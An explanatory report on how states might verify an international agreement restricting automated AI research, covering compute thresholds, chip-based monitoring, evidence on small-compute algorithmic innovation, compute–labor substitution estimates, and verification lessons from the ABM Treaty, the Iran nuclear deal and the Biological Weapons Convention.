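# Verifying international agreements that restrict automated AI research

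## What an agreement would restrict, and what it means to verify it

In automated AI research, AI systems do most of the work of improving AI systems, including proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. Some researchers want governments to limit it by treaty because they fear it could speed up AI progress until no one can manage the risks. No such treaty exists. If states negotiate one, the United States and China will probably be at its center, and neither will take the other's word that it is complying. Verification means the methods one party uses to gain justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. States have long experience verifying limits on missiles and reactors, which are large and stay in place, but research done on computers leaves much less to observe.

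### Training, inference and the research cycle

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training is the computation that sets them. The developer gives the model data or tasks, measures how far its outputs fall short, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the model is called inference, and anyone who has the finished weights can do it. The outputs may go to paying customers or to the developer's own staff, including those working on the next model.

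Analysts measure the size of a computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a chip. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that rate. To compare chips of different speeds, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. At the 40% rate, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five years to perform 10^24.

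A cycle of research might begin when a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if its training data came in a different order. She writes the code, trains a small model twice, once with each order, and compares how well the two versions predict text that neither has seen. If the new order works better, she tries it at ten times the size, and then larger again, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in big ones. The idea goes into a flagship training run only after it passes these tests. A treaty that limited only large training runs would therefore leave most of the work before the flagship run unrestricted.

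AI systems now do much of the work in the middle of the research cycle, such as writing code, launching experiments and sorting through logs, and they can also suggest ideas. People still set most of the priorities and decide which results deserve an expensive test. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that AI companies are working to automate their engineers and researchers but that humans are still important in the process. He expects this balance to shift substantially within several years, and he thinks AI systems might do most or even all of the research by the time an agreement took effect. An AI researcher can be copied and is harder for inspectors to find than a human one, but monitoring it closely raises fewer legal and moral objections.

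### The political setting in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter about the speed of AI development. Governments have also begun to talk, but about something much narrower than a limit on research.

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that both governments described the outcome in similar terms, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". The topics for the dialogue described below do not include limits on research. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described his expectations for the dialogue in a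 speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, ways of keeping human judgment in command, and direct alerts about serious incidents. On the Chinese side, the commentary account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected talks on a shared classification of AI risks, on what each country must report and how fast, and on a wider role for other countries.

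The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. No written statement from the talks included this oral understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and no limit on research was reported. The two countries' AI dialogue was to follow on 27 November, though only one report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gives that date. A commentary of 24 November, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), treated the dialogue as still to come.

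Some of this could still be useful groundwork, because two governments that cannot agree on what counts as a severe loss of control are unlikely to agree on which experiments to forbid. But in an alert channel each side reports its own incidents and nobody checks, whereas verification requires a state to let its rival inspect it. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters after the September summit that the United States led China by at least a year, and added, "I'm not looking to open it up." He was ruling out closer integration with China rather than inspections, but it is hard to see how someone who holds that view would welcome Chinese inspectors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

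### What a full agreement might contain

Researchers have nonetheless drafted such agreements in some detail. The most explicit draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. The institute's researchers regard superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a likely cause of human extinction. The draft proposes a coalition under a US–China executive council, with a technical body to coordinate restrictions and verification. Other states would join over time, some under pressure.

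The draft has two main parts. Its chip controls sort training runs by size:

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval, and the coalition monitors it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper threshold is low by current standards. The draft's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. To enforce the thresholds, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how their owners use them. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

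The other part restricts research that advances AI toward superintelligence and research that would undermine the verification system, such as methods for spreading one training run across many scattered sites. The draft distinguishes research that authorities would monitor from research they would ban, and "restricted research" here means only the banned kind. Deciding where to draw the line between the two is a separate, hard drafting problem.

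Both parts are needed because better algorithms and data let a developer get a more capable model out of the same number of FLOP, so a cap on computation alone becomes looser every year. The chip controls also leave small numbers of chips unmonitored, and these can be enough to develop new algorithms. Scher cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half were developed with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, half of what the draft would let anyone own unmonitored.

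Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing beneficial AI capabilities, giving up the American lead, imposing costs on industry and risking leaks of secrets through verification. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist, and that advances in AI could make the plan less effective the longer states wait. Someone who puts the risk of extinction far below their 10% reference point may well think the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. But even a milder agreement, one that slowed automated research or allowed it only under supervision, would need some way to tell whether a laboratory was doing more than it admitted.

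In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", published another full proposal, "AI 2040: Plan A", with an analysis of covert projects.

### What verification has to show

The working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, divides verification into four goals. To illustrate them, suppose a state declares one data center with 10,000 chips. It reports that 9,000 run an existing model for customers and 1,000 do permitted research, and it provides a description of the models, data and code involved. The state could be cheating in four ways.

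- The report could be false. The state says that a certain model came out of a certain training run, when in fact it used other data or a different method. Inspectors therefore have to confirm that declared models and outputs came about as claimed.
- The report could be true and the activity forbidden. The code is exactly the code that ran, and it contains a training method that the agreement bans. Inspectors have to test whether the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
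- The report could leave something out. Two thousand of the chips that supposedly serve customers spend their nights on experiments. Inspectors have to account for all the computing that a known facility does.
- There could be another facility. Everything about the declared data center is in order, and the banned work goes on somewhere else, in a secret data center or on a large number of scattered chips. Inspectors need grounds for confidence that no such place exists.

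If a regime meets three of these goals but not the other, a cheating state has an obvious place to put its project. Effective verification at declared sites may even push violations toward hidden ones.

To reach the goals, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, with one layer tapping the network between chips and the other using sensors to measure quantities such as power draw. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and each state's own intelligence services. Any one layer, fully built, could in principle verify compliance by itself. Baker and colleagues, whose paper has not yet been formally peer reviewed, think states could eventually have all six. They also say that much of the technology is unbuilt or untested, and that an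 evader could probably get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research on them advances considerably. The layers that rely on people could start soonest, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a secret project needs and how loyal they are.

The framework covers only large-scale computing, defined as thousands of AI chips in use for several months. This limit matters a great deal for research because the definition includes a flagship training run but excludes a three-day experiment on eight chips. If such an experiment takes place outside a large data center, the layers that monitor hardware may not detect it.

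Verification also can't show that a rule is a good one. Inspectors may establish beyond doubt that a model took less than 10^24 FLOP to train, and the model may still be dangerous. But inspectors don't always have to detect a violation of the restriction. A treaty can make refusing them access a breach in itself.

### Who might cheat, and the catalogue of countermeasures

How hard all this is depends on who is breaking the rules. Scher works with three kinds of violator.

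A covert state project, which has been compared to a secret Manhattan Project, has money, professional secrecy and perhaps its own hidden data centers. The main difficulty is finding it, because the verification body may not know that it exists.

A known developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, is highly competent at AI and generally law-abiding. Inspectors know where it is and can sit in its offices, but its legitimate work, which might include serving existing models, is hard to tell apart from the banned work.

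A small independent group, such as a few academics who reject the treaty on principle, has little hardware and would probably make slow progress unless it found an entirely new approach. Its hardware could easily fall below any threshold the treaty might set. But such people sometimes reveal themselves, because someone who breaks the rules out of conviction may want to publish.

The law itself would shrink all three groups. Scher guesses that once states made the research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate is also of little use for predicting effort in a covert state project, whose staff would be working on their government's orders.

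Against these violators he sets a catalogue of 28 mechanisms, grouped by what they target.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | AI-assisted code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans, tests for unexplained capability gains |
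| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods and data, monitoring of inference content, restricting chips to approved models |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing the development or spread of AI systems able to do AI research |

Within each group, Scher ranks the entries by an informal judgment of costs and benefits, placing whistleblowers first against covert projects. Five of the 28 entries are not verification in the usual sense. For example, a head of government's public declaration that secret AI projects are a serious crime may give a rival some reassurance, but it doesn't reveal what laboratories are doing. Several others have close precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member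 state, which has no right to refuse, though no member has ever demanded one.

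## Why gains from software alone are harder to verify than large training runs

A cap on the size of training runs is one of the easier AI rules to check. A run above a high threshold needs hundreds or thousands of chips, joined by a fast network, for weeks or months, and its size alone determines whether it broke the rule. But experiments in restricted research can be small, and inspectors can't tell from an experiment's size whether the agreement allows it.

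### How inspectors could check a training run

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) worked out how one state might verify another's training runs. (Chinchilla is DeepMind's 2022 language model.) He assumes that the owner of the chips will cheat if it expects to get away with it, and that it may have help from a government's hackers.

In this scheme, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, pauses the work at random moments and copies the model weights in the chip's memory. The timing has to be random, or the owner could swap in innocent weights just beforehand. The firmware then computes a hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint of the copy, and stores it where the owner can't alter it. The owner keeps the copy, so inspectors don't need to see the weights.

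The developer also keeps a transcript of every training run, which records the data, the settings and a series of intermediate weights. For each fingerprint that inspectors find, the developer has to produce a transcript leading to the matching weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original did, so inspectors re-run parts of it and check that each part leads from one set of intermediate weights to roughly the next. They can't require an exact match because hardware doesn't reproduce a training run exactly. Shavit left a reliable test for forged transcripts as an open problem. From a genuine transcript, inspectors can work out how much computation the run took and what data went into it.

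All this fails if the owner has chips that nobody knows about, or has tampered with the firmware. Shavit therefore wants governments to track chips from the few factories that make them, and inspectors to examine a random sample by hand. If a run used a fraction q of all chips, and each of those chips has a probability r of holding an incriminating snapshot, the chance that a random sample of s chips contains no such snapshot is (1 − qr)^s. When q is small, halving the run's share of chips roughly doubles the sample needed for the same chance of detection.

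Shavit estimated that in a world with ten million chips, inspectors would need to check about 6,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a training run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. For a run the size of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, they would need to check 2.4 million a year. He also estimated that about 230 inspectors could police runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. It would take more inspectors now if the world has more chips than he assumed.

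Shavit acknowledges that the scheme would have to exempt some chips, because firmware can't easily distinguish training a model from simulating the climate. He would also like to exempt chips for education and small-scale research, where compliance would be prohibitively expensive. That second exemption is sensible in a treaty about giant models, but it would cover much of what a treaty about research is supposed to restrict.

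### How little an experiment needs

The evidence that important AI research can require little computation comes mainly from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each innovation, he added up the computation behind every model in the paper that introduced it and recorded the hardware. He then examined how many of the 36 would have been possible under various limits on computation and hardware.

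The limit of 8 H100s mentioned earlier would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would a cap on total computation at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The experiments for the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips. A single H100 could repeat them in little more than a day. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed only brief tests. Some of these still needed many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training across machines, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

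Barnett's numbers could be too low or too high. He counted only published experiments, which leaves out failures, later tests at larger scale, and anything that companies such as OpenAI keep private. He also left out post-training, the later stages that shape how a model reasons and behaves. But the researchers he studied had little reason to limit their experiments, and under a cap they would presumably run smaller ones and abandon bad ideas sooner.

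In his data, the computation required also rises by a factor of about 2.5 a year, among innovations that took a measurable amount. If that continued to 2028, the typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, which are much harder to hide. But research may not need this growth. Researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments, so the trend may partly reflect the hardware they had available.

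The table quantifies the difference from a large training run. Its figures are based on an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for each H100, the 40% rate mentioned earlier.

| Computation | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP (an experiment) | Less than 1 | Under 2 days |
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins in the draft agreement) | 3 | 18 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (the draft's ban begins) | 290 | 5 years |
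| 10^26 FLOP (a very large training run) | 29,000 | About 500 years |

On 8 chips, the experiment in the top row takes under four days. The draft lets anyone keep 16 chips unmonitored, which could run about 200 such experiments a year, each far below the level at which the draft requires approval. At this scale, the chip controls that Scher and colleagues propose can do little to verify their separate ban on research. A hidden project would also have to conceal the chips that run the AI systems designing the experiments and reading the results.

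Shavit's snapshots would not help much either. He assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days, so an experiment that occupies 8 chips for under four days would leave about three snapshots. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to examine more than four-fifths of the world's chips. And a snapshot would prove only that someone had trained a small model, which is legal. To tell whether the experiment was restricted research, inspectors would have to understand its purpose. As Shavit points out, beneficial and harmful training use the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

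A large training run also produces a file of weights that the developer has to store and guard, whereas a better training method might be a few lines of code that a researcher could memorize and take elsewhere.

Better methods loosen a cap on training runs by reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Barnett cites an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^24 in a little over four years. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. A version of Llama 3 that performed about as well or worse took 30.8 million hours on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but even a much smaller saving would matter for a treaty that counts FLOP.

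### The objection from scale

Many ideas fail at larger scales, but some look unimpressive until they are tested with a lot of computing power. If most valuable ideas are of the second kind, someone with eight hidden chips can't do much harm, and a cap on large runs also restricts research.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this view. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern features from a small language model and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. The features they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total, and other published innovations for less than another tenfold, which left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

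The researchers found a likely explanation when they compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, and the gap kept widening. By extending these trends to the computing budgets of 2023, the researchers could account for an efficiency gain of about 3,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to Transformers and the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing a computing budget between a bigger model and more data.

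Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could slow the discovery of new algorithms as well as their use, since the best ideas may show only modest gains in a small test. The Chinchilla rule, for example, replaced a 2020 rule that was wrong partly because the experiments behind it were too small.

AI companies' spending also suggests that large experiments matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. The company would probably not pay for so much experimental computing if eight chips worked just as well. The paper also reports, citing Gundlach's work, that pretraining efficiency improves about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At 1.5-fold a year, a hundredfold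 gain takes more than eleven years instead of four, so a low cap would weaken much more slowly.

This is a good objection, but it is less reassuring than it first seems. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, tiny by current standards, and the 88% figure depends on extending trends far beyond the scale of their experiments. An idea can also bring large gains at scale and still take little compute to find. The Transformer, the most important innovation in their analysis, was developed on eight chips that are now old.

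The "scale" here is also modest by the standards of a treaty. The 2023 budget is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about 24 days. That is just above the draft agreement's monitoring threshold and far below its ban at 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would not have prevented these gains. Future innovations may need far more computation to produce gains, but treaty drafters can't count on that.

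### Does computing power limit automated research?

The objection matters more once AI systems do the research, because labor could then become very plentiful. If a laboratory with a fixed number of chips suddenly had a thousand times as many capable researchers, progress might speed up enormously, or the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. The dispute is about whether software-only acceleration is possible, meaning faster AI progress from better algorithms, data and training methods without more computing hardware.

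Economists measure how easily labor can replace computing with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is how strongly firms switch from one input to another when relative prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, and firms respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, then σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for a shortage of computing. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of computing limits the speed of research no matter how much labor is added. When σ is 0, adding researchers without adding computing has no effect.

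Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got incompatible answers depending on how they measured computing. When they used raw FLOP, σ was 2.58, which makes computing and labor strong substitutes. When they counted how many experiments near the size of a flagship model a company could run, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that computing and labor are strong complements.

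The answers conflict because two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A FLOP became much cheaper, and companies bought far more computing per employee, which looks like substitution of computing for labor. But flagship models grew so fast that the price of one near-flagship experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share of their money on the input that was becoming more expensive, as firms do when they can't manage without it. Which answer is right depends on whether researchers need experiments close to flagship size, which can't be determined from spending data.

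The data are also thin, with 27 yearly observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing. They acknowledge that this amounts to holding the number of near-flagship experiments constant, a serious weakness in an estimate of how companies trade off those experiments against labor. The later figure of 90% for experiments suggests a very different ratio, although the two sources may define research computing differently.

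No better estimate seems to have appeared since. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) cites them when discussing a possible bottleneck but leaves the bottleneck out of its model.

Tom Davidson approached the problem from the other end in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that he describes as rough. He asked how fast research could go with unlimited labor and today's chips. The standard formula is

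R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

R is the pace of research, K is computing and L is labor, each set to 1 today. He assumes computing and labor have equal weights. If ρ is negative and L grows without limit, the labor term approaches zero and R approaches 2^(1/|ρ|).

| σ | ρ | Highest possible speed, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
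| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, had pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would limit the speed-up to about sixfold. Davidson finds any limit below tenfold implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He argues that studies of manufacturing cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, and that they measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* makes the related point that σ describes inputs at one moment, whereas ideas found this month can make the same chips more productive next month.

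Davidson disputes the view that algorithmic progress depends on near-flagship experiments, observing that the world could run fewer and fewer of them over the past decade, yet progress didn't slow. This is probably his best argument, but Gundlach's results weaken it. If much of the measured progress came from using a few scale-dependent ideas on ever larger computers, its steady pace is poor evidence about what would happen with a fixed number of chips. Davidson's range for ρ comes from judgment and conversations with AI researchers, not measurement.

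Forecasts of software gains vary widely. Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements would increase effective training computation at least 100,000-fold within a year. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated about a 60% chance of a smaller gain, more than three years of progress in under one year. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point gain on a standard index of AI capability made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the current figure is 9% and think it has been rising.

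### What each answer would mean for verification

If computing and labor are strong complements, controlling chips is enough to prevent most of the gains from automated research. A state could run a million AI researchers and still make slow progress without chips for their experiments. Inspectors could concentrate on large stocks of chips, and a violator would have to divert enough of them to leave a noticeable gap in a data center's accounts. Inspectors would still need a way to tell experiments from other uses of the same chips.

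If automated researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing better small experiments, restricting the chips available for experiments achieves much less. Inspectors would then have to monitor the automated researchers, including which models are running and what they are working on. Inspectors would also have less time. Monthly inspections are frequent enough for a training run that lasts a hundred days, but they may not be if a laboratory can make a year's progress in a few months.

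The intermediate position in Forethought's note is closer to the second case than it sounds. With ρ at −0.2, there is a limit, but it makes little difference while total research labor is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. It becomes important only at around 100,000 times, and a treaty meant to prevent runaway progress has to work well before that point.

Until someone measures σ properly, negotiators would be wise to assume that labor and computing are substitutes. If that assumption is wrong, they will have accepted more intrusive inspections than they needed, but if they wrongly assume complements, inspectors could go on certifying compliance while the research continues on a few racks of chips. The best test would be for companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing, which is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how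 much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The managers' answers would be guesses, but informed by their experience of making that trade-off every week.

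## How earlier treaties tried to verify limits on research

Most arms control agreements limit things inspectors can count, such as missiles or tonnes of nerve agent. A few also restrict the research behind those weapons, and their drafters faced much the same problem as drafters of an AI treaty would.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defenses against each other's long-range missiles. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* recounts that Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress that limiting defenses would also weaken the incentive to keep deploying offensive missiles. Article V of the treaty also covered work that comes before deployment. Each side undertook "not to develop, test, or deploy"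 ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's ban started at development and did not cover research, because a limit on research would have been very hard to verify. The ban's scope therefore depended on what "develop" meant. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that development began when a prototype or rough working model left the laboratory for field testing. An important reason for drawing the line there was that satellites and other national technical means could observe field tests but not laboratory work. Soviet negotiators implicitly accepted this reading, but the two sides never wrote it down as an agreed definition.

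The treaty provided for no inspectors, so its other limits also had to concern things visible from outside. The State Department (1972) explained in a letter to President Nixon that each side would rely on its own national technical means and would neither interfere with the other's nor deliberately conceal its activities. A joint commission would discuss any doubts. Tests could take place only at named ranges, two American and one Soviet, unless both governments agreed to add more, and neither country could have more than 15 launchers at its ranges. According to *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the American delegation would identify forbidden tests by regarding a missile as "tested in an ABM mode" if, for example, the missile flew against a target that followed the path of a strategic missile.

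The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward, so that they would be of little use in defending the interior. In 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 kilometers from the nearest border. The Soviet government claimed that it was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty allowed large radars for that purpose anywhere. The Americans pointed to its location, its direction and its resemblance to other Soviet early-warning radars, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that it violated the treaty. Satellites could easily see the radar, but the dispute lasted six years because the exception depended on what the radar was for.

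Indoor research was harder to judge. In the 1980s the US Defense Department described a laser at Sary Shagan, the Soviet test range, as probably able to attack satellites. The building used five megawatts of electricity and had a large device for aiming a beam, which may have contributed to the alarm. American visitors in 1989 found a 20-kilowatt laser, about a hundredth as powerful as the largest American weapon laser, and a second system that combined the beams of 19 very weak lasers. Intelligence analysts had correctly identified a laser laboratory, but its power supply was a poor guide to the research inside.

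### The 1985 dispute over what the ban covered

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, launched in 1983, included work on lasers and interceptors in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such systems if they used new technology. The dispute that followed was more about which technologies the ban covered than about where laboratory research ended and field testing began.

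Article II of the ABM Treaty defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Supporters of the new, "broad" reading treated this list as complete, so that Article V covered only mobile systems built with 1972 technology. Lasers would fall under a separate agreed statement about systems "based on other physical principles", which required the two sides to discuss limits on them. Under this reading, the United States could develop and test a laser in space but could not deploy it without Soviet agreement.

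In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, the introduction to a study by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's minority staff objected that the older reading would reduce the program to endless research and leave the country undefended. *Weighing the Evidence*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, added that important projects needed long planning, which could start only once the government adopted the broad reading. These arguments about what the United States needed don't establish what it had agreed to in 1972.

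Almost all the senior American negotiators rejected the broad reading. They argued that the word "currently" showed that the list was illustrative, and that the definition covered anything built to stop strategic missiles. The State Department's 1972 letter supports them on the definition, since it explains that the treaty defines a system by its function. But the letter's discussion of future systems mentions only their deployment, which supporters of the broad reading could cite. Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the older reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

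The older reading also left room for creative legal arguments. The Pentagon planned an experiment in which a laser in space would fire at rockets, and argued that this would not count as a test against missiles. One of its reasons was that the target rockets would accelerate downward, whereas a real missile accelerates upward. Smith's definition had settled when a ban on development began to apply but not which devices it covered, and that question kept coming up as technology changed.

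### Iran's centrifuges and Section T

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, contained two very different kinds of research limit, one on centrifuges and one on bomb design. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium useful in reactors and bombs, so better centrifuges would let Iran produce material for a bomb faster.

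For ten years Iran could test only certain advanced centrifuges with uranium, and only in small numbers. It could run, for example, a single IR-5 machine and a linked group of up to ten IR-4s. For 15 years all tests with uranium had to take place at one pilot plant at Natanz. Iran also could not accumulate enriched uranium from the research, so that the experiments could not become a way of producing it.

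The deal let Iranian scientists model new centrifuge designs on computers, including at universities. But during the first ten years they needed approval from a joint commission of the parties before building a prototype for mechanical testing. As in 1972, the drafters left early work unrestricted and applied the limit only once there was a physical object.

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could count Iran's centrifuges. In May 2019 they reported that Iran had installed up to 33 IR-6 centrifuges, and the parties discussed whether the text allowed that many. The United States had left the deal a year earlier, and in September 2019 Iran announced that it would no longer observe the research limits. Within days the agency reported that 22 IR-4s, one IR-5, 30 IR-6s and three IR-6s machines (a variant of the IR-6) were installed or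 being installed. Verification gave the other governments a prompt and precise account of what Iran was doing, but it did not save the deal.

Section T, the part of the deal on weapon design, had no comparable arrangement. Iran promised in that section not to design or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. It also promised not to work on certain detonation systems, high-speed cameras and neutron sources suitable for a bomb, although the joint commission could approve the detonation systems and cameras for other purposes.

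In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, told Reuters that the agency's tools for verifying Section T of the Iran nuclear deal were limited. In other sections Iran had agreed to declare its activities, place them under safeguards or give inspectors access, but he could find no such commitment in Section T. Russia argued that the section was outside the agency's mandate. Later that year the IAEA's regular reports began to list Section T among the commitments the agency was verifying, but did not describe what inspectors had done to check it.

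Concern about simulations was justified. In its final assessment of Iran's past work, in December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had modeled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though it described the calculations as incomplete and fragmented. The agency had relied heavily on documents and intelligence from other governments, and it reached its conclusion at least six years after the work. Simulations can run on ordinary computers that are also used for legitimate engineering, whereas detonation systems and special cameras have to be bought or built, which someone may notice.

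Section T is probably the closest precedent for a ban on automated AI research, because it banned a type of computation based on its purpose. Although the drafters could name that purpose precisely, the agency still had little means of checking compliance.

### Biological weapons

The ban in the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, also depends on purpose. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban does not mention research, and the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

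The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but no clear picture of the program until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. The violation had gone on for most of two decades in institutes that could pass for medical research centers.

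In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study the scientific and technical aspects of verification. By 1993 the group had examined 21 possible measures. Some could work from a distance, such as reading scientific publications, collecting declarations and using satellites. Others required access to a site, including interviews, audits, sampling and permanent monitoring. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that combinations could help distinguish permitted from prohibited activities.

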